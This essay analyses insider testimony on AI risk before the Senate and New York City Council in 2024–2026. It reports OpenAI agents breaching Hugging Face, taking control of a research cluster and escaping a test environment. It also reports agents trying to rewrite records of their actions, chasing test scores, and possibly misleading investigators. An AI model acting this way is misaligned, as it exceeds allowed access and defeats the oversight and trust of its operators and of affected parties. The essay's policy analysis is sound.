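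### Jurassic Park and the other incidents

Kokotajlo complained that METR could investigate only one of several incidents. He compared this to being invited to look into a worker's death at Jurassic Park by a host who will not discuss "the numerous other dinosaur escapes". The comparison was risky because his critics had long said that his fears came from films, but his point was about the terms of an investigation and does not depend on the film.

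The published record largely supports him. OpenAI acknowledged that agents had used message boards during training since May, and that from 13 to 19 July they attacked OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster. The outside investigation did not cover either of these. The day before it admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI also said that, in a separate case, it had paused an unreleased model after the model escaped its test environment and posted to the software site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

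The word "blocked" was a little unfair to OpenAI. The investigators had agreed to the limits in advance and called the arrangement an excellent precedent, and OpenAI twice invited them back after an initial two days. OpenAI also said in July that it had found no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI, the company under investigation, set the dates, supplied the records and could remove non-public information from the published report.

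The main outside inquiry into AI misbehaviour illustrates Kokotajlo's broader worry better than his film does, because the investigators already depended on AI to learn what AI had done. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and could not read them all in six days. AI agents did much of the reading, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators found errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them.

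### His two proposals

Kokotajlo asked Congress for much more transparency and for limits on the computing power companies use to automate research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each devote about half their computing power to AI research and development, and suggested cutting that to perhaps 10 per cent. The rest could go to serving customers and to safety research.

Cutting research's share of computing power from 50 to 10 per cent would leave it with a fifth of what it has now. The effect would fade as the companies acquired more chips. If a company's total doubled every year, it would grow fivefold in about 2.3 years, and research at 10 per cent would be back to its old level. The limit would gain time, and "Pacing the Frontier" had called for the option to do that. It would also need inspectors who could distinguish research on making models more capable from research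 on making them safer, which is difficult because a single experiment can do both.

He said that Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk all agreed on the need to pace AI development but had not meaningfully done so. OpenAI had offered some evidence to the contrary in August, when it said that it had paused some training and put its largest planned run on hold while it improved security. Kokotajlo sensibly proposed settling such disputes by checking whether progress towards automated research slowed. That would require the companies to publish their progress, so his second proposal depends on the first.

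### Liability, and the argument over China

Hawley was more interested in liability. He told the hearing, according to Roll Call, that AI agents are "a product" and that a company should be responsible if it makes one recklessly and it shuts down a hospital or a bank. The day before, he had announced a bill that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to users who set an agent to commit crimes.

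Ohm thought some existing law could already apply, including negligence, product liability and rules against unfair or deceptive business practices, but that it would take years of confusing cases to find out how. Criminal hacking law is harder to use because prosecutors often have to prove intent, and it is unclear whose intent counts when no person told an agent to attack. He favoured strict liability when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure.

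Hawley's bill and Ohm's proposal could produce different results in the same case. Under a recklessness rule, an injured company has to show that the developer ignored a serious risk. The signs OpenAI missed in May would help Hugging Face show this, but OpenAI's lawyers could answer that it had tested its barriers and that the agents used weaknesses nobody knew about. That defence would fail under strict liability, but OpenAI might still owe nothing, because Hugging Face suffered no physical injury and probably no damage to critical infrastructure.

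On 29 September, before Congress had acted, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the breach. It sought no money, only a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, had praised OpenAI's cooperation.

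Liability is suited to harms that a company can afford to pay for. It gives OpenAI a reason to keep its agents out of hospitals, but a payment after the event is little use against the disasters that Coxon and Kokotajlo describe. After one of those, there may be no solvent company left to sue, or no court to hear the case. Blumenthal urged support for another of Hawley's bills, which he had co-sponsored. That bill would at least apply before a disaster, by having the Department of Energy test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control.

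The senators disagreed most about China, though not strictly along party lines. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa, both Republicans, stressed the need to stay competitive, and Ernst said that China would not pause if the United States did. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, felt caught "between a rock and a hard place" for the same reason. Gallego doubted the premise, asking why a government that tightly restricts the internet and social media would let rogue AI agents operate unchecked in its economy.

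Gallego's argument is sound but incomplete. A government that wants control has its own reasons to fear losing it to machines. But Beijing could restrict what agents do in public while letting its laboratories race ahead in private, and the Hugging Face attack began in a private test. Ernst's argument applies more strongly to Kokotajlo's limit on computing power than to his call for transparency, since a company can tell a regulator about its accidents without slowing down.

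Andy Kim of New Jersey, the senior Democrat, thought more people now understood that voluntary commitments were not enough. President Trump had taken the opposite approach the day before, when AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House.

### The hearing at City Hall

Five days later, on 5 October, Kokotajlo repeated much of his case to New York City Council. In the intervening days, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff. The council heard from 106 speakers over ten hours, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026). CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* (2026) reports that city officials called it the first such hearing in the nation and the world, though that can be true only of city governments, because the Senate had been questioning AI executives since 2023.

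The council used its powers more forcefully than the Senate subcommittee had. It subpoenaed Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, while Coxon came voluntarily. A subpoena can strengthen the position of a willing witness who owes a former employer confidentiality, because the law then requires an answer. *'These firms owe it to the public'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed to appear under oath, and that the council subpoenaed Musk's company SpaceXAI. A spokesperson for the council's speaker, Julie Menin, said that SpaceXAI had responded but would probably not send anyone (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*).

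Coxon had left Anthropic only a month earlier and had the most recent experience of the companies' research. He testified that he had spent the end of his time there trying to "automate" himself, and that AI was close to being able to do the job. He also said that AI wrote most of the companies' code and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore" (Gioino, 2026, *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*). His first-hand account supported Kokotajlo's description of the industry and matched what Selsam had written about OpenAI. A company could check his claim about code review by counting how many changes to its code a person had reviewed.

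Coxon then went much further, saying he thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control" of AI on the current path, possibly ending in extinction. His work at two companies gave him good reason to worry about unchecked code, but no basis for estimating the odds of that outcome.

### Turner and Google's Pentagon contract

Turner's testimony had two largely unrelated parts. He estimated the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". He also told the council how he had tried to change a Google contract with the Pentagon that he said had no restrictions against "killer robots or mass spying".

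Turner had sent 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight measures to Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive. Hassabis passed them to Allan Dafoe and Owen Larter, two senior policy executives. According to Turner, Dafoe and Larter never finished evaluating the proposals, and Google signed the contract while the evaluation was pending. Turner left the company in June and told the council that he had felt ashamed of working there.

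Few of the insiders who have testified since 2024 have been as specific as Turner. He named the people involved and described an existing contract, so Google's emails could confirm the order of events and the contract could show what limits it contained. He was hardly neutral, since he opposed the deal and resigned over it. Executives may have had reasons for the delay that nobody told him, and Hassabis may have had no power to stop a contract that Google's leaders wanted.

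If Turner is right, safety staff at Google had little say in an important decision, which was also Margaret Mitchell's complaint in 2024. A contract without limits on surveillance is serious even if no AI escapes human control. But people would decide how the Pentagon used Google's AI, so the contract provides almost no support for Turner's figure of one in three.

### Four numbers for four different things

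The estimates given that autumn are hard to compare, because each concerns a different event.

| Who | Event | Estimated chance | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | More than 10 per cent | Within the next decade |
| Kokotajlo | Companies automate AI research | About 50 per cent | End of 2028 |
| Coxon | Humanity loses control of AI | More than 50 per cent, on the current path | No date |
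| Turner | AI takeover | Roughly one in three | No date |

Coxon and Turner may disagree less than it seems from their numbers, because people could lose control of AI gradually, by depending on systems they no longer understand, without any AI seizing power. But the two men may simply disagree. Without dates or definitions, only the disaster itself could show which of them was closer.

Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not quantify the worst-case risk. Three of the companies sent policy staff, while Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who runs the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, so at least one of the four witnesses knew the technical work well.

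Declining to give a number is defensible. A nuclear plant operator can estimate the chance of a meltdown partly from decades of records on pump and valve failures. AI companies have no comparable records, and an invented figure would have been worse than none. But Amodei had publicly put odds on a catastrophe, and Hubinger had given his own estimate a month before the hearing, so Anthropic's leaders could hardly treat the question as meaningless.

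The companies' answer may have been more useful to legislators than the former employees' odds. A council member who doubted Coxon's figure could still be troubled that the companies building the technology could not say how bad things might get. That ignorance also makes it hard to design a proportionate law, as Newsom had argued when he vetoed SB 1047.

Menin called the hearing to weigh a package of AI bills. She said whistleblowers "deserve to be protected, rewarded and heard", and invited other employees to come forward, confidentially if they preferred. After the hearing, the bills still needed a council vote before they could go to the mayor. Hawley's liability bill was at an even earlier stage on 30 September, when he said he planned to introduce it.

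### The evidence in 2024 and in 2026

By the time of the 2026 hearings, Hugging Face had announced that it had been attacked, OpenAI had admitted that its agents were responsible, and outside investigators had read the agents' messages, so nobody had to rely on a former employee's word. In September 2024, senators had to decide whether to believe the insiders, because Saunders had given no details of OpenAI's security gaps and Kokotajlo's account of Microsoft's test in India was second-hand.

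The new evidence was also about AI itself, whereas most of the 2024 testimony concerned deadlines, budgets and contracts. Saunders had raised the possibility that a model could learn to hide its misbehaviour from the people supervising it. In 2026, Painter could describe agents that had tried to rewrite the record of their actions.

Insiders deserve only part of the credit for this. Hugging Face caught the intruders, OpenAI published the most detailed timeline, and METR and Redwood Research checked part of the story. The former employees mainly told legislators what they thought the breach meant. Coxon's testimony about unchecked code was the most important exception, because it concerned everyday work at the companies, which neither report on the breach had examined.

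The breach did not confirm their forecasts. The agents were pursuing a better score on a test, they often interfered with one another, and a company much smaller than OpenAI stopped them. A takeover would require far more capable systems, goals that conflict with people's on a much larger scale, and the failure of every later attempt to regain control. Hobbhahn called the recent incidents "our warning shots" and said that next time people might not be so lucky. His fear is reasonable, but senators still had to judge for themselves how likely an escalation was.

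The breach also complicated the advice that witnesses had given in 2024. Toner and Saunders wanted companies to test their models more thoroughly before releasing them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during that kind of test, and most of them ran on a model that the company never intended to release. A law that applied only after public release would have applied too late to prevent the attack.

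## Whether insider testimony weakened the science-fiction charge

Between June 2024 and October 2026, insiders made their case in three letters and at three hearings.

| Date | Forum | Speakers | Oath or subpoena | Kinds of testimony | Incidents described | Legislative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June 2024 | Right to Warn letter | 13 current and former staff, 11 of them from OpenAI | Neither | Belief; practice (contracts) | None, though Kokotajlo told the press about GPT-4 in India | Warren and Trahan questioned OpenAI |
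| 22 August 2024 | Letter on SB 1047 | Saunders and Kokotajlo | Neither | Mostly practice | GPT-4 in India; a security breach | Legislature passed the bill, Newsom vetoed it |
| 9 September 2024 | Statement on SB 1047 | More than 110 current and former staff | Neither | Belief, with an undated forecast | None | Newsom vetoed the bill |
| 17 September 2024 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Toner, Saunders, Mitchell, Harris | Oath | Belief, practice and forecast | Weak security around GPT-4; India; rushed GPT-4o tests | Three questioners later co-sponsored a whistleblower bill |
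| 30 September 2026 | Senate Homeland Security subcommittee | Kokotajlo and four outside experts | By invitation; Altman declined | Mostly forecast | Hugging Face breach | Hawley announced a liability bill the day before |
| 5 October 2026 | New York City Council | Coxon, Kokotajlo, Turner and staff of four companies | Subpoenas for Kokotajlo and Turner; Coxon volunteered | Belief, practice and forecast | Hugging Face breach; Google's Pentagon contract | Council weighed ten bills |

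Anyone who followed the news closely already knew about most of these incidents. Saunders and Kokotajlo linked their 2024 letter to press stories, and Toner cited public reporting. Stan reports that Turner had described the Pentagon contract in an essay in July 2026, three months before he told the council about it. The main exception is Saunders's claim that hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4. Chen quotes Julie Menin, the council's speaker, as saying that whistleblowers "are why the world learned of the potential dangers of AI", which gives them too much credit. Hugging Face and OpenAI announced the breach themselves, and Blumenthal quoted Altman on the threat to humanity in May 2023.

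The six cases also involved fewer people than the table suggests, since Kokotajlo took part in five and Saunders in four. None of the six had clearly led to a law by the time of the New York hearing. California enacted SB 53 in 2025, but Wiener carried its whistleblower protections over from SB 1047.

### How much weight the witnesses deserve

Staff who resign over safety are an unusual group. Those who thought the precautions were adequate had no reason to leave over them, and committees rarely invite contented employees. A panel of former staff leaves out people like Joshua Achiam, who worried about AGI but was still at OpenAI when he called the Right to Warn letter a serious error. Coxon's experience was also narrower than it first appeared. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months when he quit, so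 most of his three years in the industry were at OpenAI.

But people who haven't quit have given similar warnings. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks both still work at Anthropic, and Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, perhaps within a few years. Hubinger works on safety, so he presumably chose his job partly because he was worried. Dan Selsam's published statement about the risk answers the objection better, because his job at OpenAI is to make models more capable.

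None of this shows how common the belief is. A committee could find out by asking each company to let an outsider survey its research staff confidentially, which would provide numbers where Toner said "many" and "some."

*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, blames the alarm on one well-funded group, a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Garry Tan made a similar complaint in 2024 about the effective altruists who backed SB 1047.

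Some of the Right to Warn signatories had ties to effective altruism, and people who read the same essays before they joined the industry may share a fear without having reached it independently. Suppose a researcher is twice as likely to warn of catastrophe if the danger is real as if it is not. One warning then doubles the odds that the danger is real. Three independent warnings multiply the odds by eight, but three warnings from people who all took their view from the same source should only double them.

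That discount matters much less for reports of how researchers work. Coxon, most recently at Anthropic, and Selsam, at OpenAI, each described researchers who had largely stopped reading code closely. They may read much of the same material, but they were describing work at two rival companies. The New York witnesses agreed more loosely. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described a reckless culture. "Reckless" is a judgement, and two of the three witnesses had worked at OpenAI, so I would not count this as three independent findings.

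Coxon and Kokotajlo both spoke against their financial interest. Solender reports that Coxon gave up his equity when he left Anthropic, but start-up equity usually takes a year to begin vesting, so after four months he may have lost only a stake he had not yet earned. Kokotajlo expected to lose about $1.7 million that was already his. American courts sometimes admit hearsay when the statement was against the speaker's own interest, because people seldom invent things that hurt them.

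The AI Now Institute's complaint about marketing also raises the possibility that insiders have come to believe their companies' publicity. Saunders overrated a model when he credited OpenAI with a gold medal it had not won. But Todd's comparison of forecasts with actual progress is the best evidence available on whether insiders generally overrate AI, and it mostly favours them. Todd scored predictions about what AI could do, however, and nobody has a comparable record of predicting how much harm it would cause.

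Casey Newton objected that the Right to Warn letter's signatories, bound by confidentiality, offered no evidence. That objection is somewhat weaker now that OpenAI and outside investigators have published so much about the Hugging Face breach. But a company still decides most of what outsiders learn. Senator Andy Kim worried at the 2026 hearing that many incidents might never become public, according to Liu.

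Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wants to make companies report serious incidents during internal testing and preserve the logs. In *The people building the most powerful AI*, Carson (2026) adds that Amodei and Altman have agreed to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. If they keep that promise, legislators will depend less on people who resign.

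The remaining objection is that the predicted dates keep moving. A senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously to Solender, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Trump put the objection more crudely on 21 September 2026, attributing the fears to "the same people" who had said everyone would be dead, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026).

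Some forecast dates have changed, and Kokotajlo's seem to have moved later by a year or so. If AGI does arrive soon, an error of a year or two will be small compared with that of Gary Marcus, who suggested 50 years in 2023. Forecasts of catastrophe are harder to defend, because a year without a disaster doesn't rule out one the next year. Legislators could ask each witness what they expect to see within 12 months, then invite them back.

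OpenAI sent Morgan Dwyer, its head of policy development and operations, to testify in New York, and Dwyer gave some of the most useful testimony there against the science-fiction charge. Neither Dwyer nor the other companies could quantify the worst-case risk, but Dwyer did not think it mattered whether the chance of catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 per cent, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Izaguirre reports that Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

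Dwyer had good reason to reassure the council and could have called the danger imaginary. The answer also makes sense as a rule for OpenAI, which should not train a model it cannot control, whether the risk is 1 per cent or 20 per cent.

### From "science fiction" to "hoax"

After September 2024, prominent politicians who dismissed the danger mostly used terms other than "science fiction". In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. His argument was about priorities and did not depend on denying the danger.

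On 14 September 2026, six days after Coxon's resignation, Trump published six posts attacking the warnings. RTL Today's *I am the hoax buster* (2026) quotes one in which he mocked the idea that "Robots will be marching into our Cities". The same day, he phoned into an interview with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, at a technology conference in Los Angeles and told the audience by speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over", according to Basu. Nvidia's chief scientist had told senators three years earlier that uncontrollable AGI was science fiction.

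The insiders described AI that writes its developers' code, breaks into computers and trains its successors. None of them had predicted marching robots, and in his posts Trump did not address any of the abilities they described.

"Hoax" is a more serious accusation than "science fiction" because it implies an intent to deceive. Insiders can answer it better than most, since the evidence that they mean what they say is much stronger than the evidence for their forecasts.

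Other politicians took the warnings seriously, though only some of them cited insiders.

| Date | Who | Position | Insiders cited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2024 | Gavin Newsom | Rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve" | No |
| 9 September 2026 | Representative Anna Paulina Luna, Republican | Called for a special session of Congress on AI | Not in the words Solender quotes |
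| 9 September 2026 | Josh Hawley | Opened an inquiry into the breach and "existential risk" | Yes, Coxon and Hubinger |
| 11 September 2026 | Anonymous senior House Democrat | Thought Coxon was wrong | Yes, to disagree |
| 14 September 2026 | Donald Trump | Called the danger a hoax | He attacked Amodei |
| 5 October 2026 | Julie Menin | Said whistleblowers had revealed AI's dangers | Yes |

Hawley is the clearest case of a legislator acting on insiders' words. Kapko reports that Hawley used Coxon's and Hubinger's posts to support his inquiry. But Hawley had been questioning AI executives since 2023, so the posts gave him new material for a view he already held. No prominent lawmaker seems to have said publicly that they used to think AI risk was science fiction and that an insider changed their mind.

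Solender reports that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action in the days after Coxon resigned. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who campaigns for an "FDA for AI", thought concern was finally breaking through in Washington (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). Tegmark has a motive to be optimistic about his own campaign, but the cause attracts both Sanders and Bannon, so it has at least reached beyond its usual audience.

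The leaders who control the House calendar were less moved. Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres, and the House had only four working days left before the November elections. *“I am the Hoax Buster,” Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that Vance and Johnson both backed Trump after his posts. On 1 December, a House subcommittee held a hearing on how AI was improving American lives, listed in the House Science Committee's *Innovation at Work* (2026). The hopeful title suggests that September's alarm did not dominate the committee's agenda, though we can't tell from it what members said at the hearing.

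### Regulatory capture and competition with China

If insiders had made the science-fiction charge impossible to defend, the people making it might have switched to arguments that work even if the danger is real. David Sacks seems at first to be an example. In late November 2026, Amodei proposed a law that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

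Sacks's earlier statements are not consistent with a simple retreat. In the week of Coxon's resignation, he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the elections, Basu reports. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him as saying of the fears, "I think this is becoming a panic". He was also already questioning the companies' motives. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he asked why they needed the government's permission to slow down.

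OpenAI had paused some training without permission, but a company that slows down alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. A law could slow all the companies at once.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks preferred product liability to a government approval system. This brought him fairly close to Hawley, though Hawley takes the danger much more seriously. Sacks's preference also weakens any claim that the whole subject is a fantasy, because liability only matters if AI products can do harm.

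Trump's version of the argument from motive contradicts the capture argument. He asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Rules that would ruin Anthropic and OpenAI could not also profit them by protecting them from smaller competitors. Trump treated the executives' willingness to accept costly rules as suspicious, though it would ordinarily be a reason to believe them.

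Marcus warned the Senate about regulatory capture in May 2023, before the insiders testified. People who want strong regulation also make this argument, so someone who makes it may fully believe in the danger. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026), the journalist Timothy Noah calls Trump a fool for rejecting regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

Legislators can also hold that belief while worrying about competition with China. Joni Ernst, who had warned that China would not pause, also wanted stronger safeguards. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, thought the United States could improve safety without losing the race, according to PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026).

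Trump wrote that Xi Jinping had "just announced" that China would not stand in AI's way, but did not say where Xi had announced it. The day before, China's minister of state security had warned that AI endangered the country's security, RTL Today reports. He feared foreign powers' use of AI, so his warning is not evidence that Beijing would agree to slow down.

The insiders may have changed the debate in a smaller way. Critics can't easily claim that no serious person believes in the danger when Anthropic's own researchers say they do. Sacks ("psyop") and Trump ("hoax") avoided this problem by questioning the speakers' honesty, both within a week of Coxon's posts. But both men were also reacting to Amodei and to an election campaign, so the timing is suggestive at most.

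### What experiments on legislators have measured

In late 2021, nearly a year before ChatGPT appeared, political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislators in an experiment on how to interest them in AI. Competition with China was already familiar enough that they used it in the experiment. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes how they randomly varied the message.

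One group received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Another received expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only background about the think tank. Each email also emphasised either competition or ethics, making six versions. The researchers recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar.

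The journal article *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* found that expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent compared with the control emails and stories raised it by 34 per cent, and concluded that the two worked equally well. These are relative increases, so if 10 in every 100 offices had responded to the control email, about 13 would have responded to either of the others. The ethical and economic messages also did equally well, regardless of party.

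This experiment is not evidence about insiders, because no former employee signed the emails and none of the stories described in the study came from inside an AI company. A click also does not establish belief, since a legislator might open a warning about AI because it sounded absurd. The result suggests that a witness need not choose between telling a story and giving technical information, but it cannot show whether senators trusted Saunders more because he had worked at OpenAI.

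Researchers could test whether insider experience weakens the science-fiction charge by sending legislators identical warnings attributed to a former OpenAI employee, a chief executive, or an academic with no ties to the industry. They would then ask the legislators whether the danger belonged to science fiction. If fewer agreed after reading the former employee's version than after reading the others, that would indicate that the speaker's experience matters in its own right. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on legislators.

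### Incidents, executives and better models

People and events other than insiders could also have changed minds in Congress. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, House members unveiled a bill to let the government shut down risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. By 10 August, House Democrats had sent OpenAI 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*. Coxon did not resign until September, so he cannot have caused the bill or the questions.

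He is a more likely cause of what followed. He posted his warning on Tuesday 8 September. By the next day, Bernie Sanders had arranged a bipartisan briefing for senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers", according to *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026). By Friday, dozens of members wanted urgent action. Amodei called for a slowdown only on Saturday, and Altman and Musk followed him, so their appeals came too late to start the alarm, though they may have sustained it.

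The insiders of 2024 had no comparable effect, although Toner and Saunders testified under oath and Kokotajlo's forecasts were just as frightening as Coxon's. One obvious difference is the breach, which prompted a bill and some pointed questions in July and August 2026 with little help from insiders beyond the cautious letter "Pacing the Frontier". The largest reaction came when a new insider warning followed a real incident. Carson argues that the breach, the researchers and the executives together made delay harder to defend. If he is right, each made the others more believable, and their effects cannot be neatly separated.

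AI was also far more capable in 2026 than in 2024, and members of Congress could see this without hearing any witness. An election was approaching, and many voters disliked data centres. Coxon's post also went viral, so he may have reached Congress mainly through the public. Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* found that public attention to AI tended to come before federal policymakers' attention. However, it found that influence only when the public discussed AI's economic side, so the finding may not apply well to a warning about extinction.

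Party loyalty could outweigh all of this. Early AI policy in the United States looked bipartisan, but *How new issues become polarized* draws on a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states to examine how such issues become partisan. Trump's posts gave Republicans a reason to dismiss the warnings no matter who delivered them, though Hawley went ahead with his hearing two weeks later.

Future events could separate these explanations better than the autumn of 2026 did. Insiders would deserve more of the credit if a researcher with Coxon's standing resigned during a quiet year and Congress reacted as strongly, and less if a serious accident produced the same reaction while the company's staff stayed silent. A rise in concern after the release of a much stronger model, with no accident or resignation, would point to the technology itself. If Republicans and Democrats heard the same witness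 and moved further apart, party would probably matter more than the witness's firsthand knowledge.
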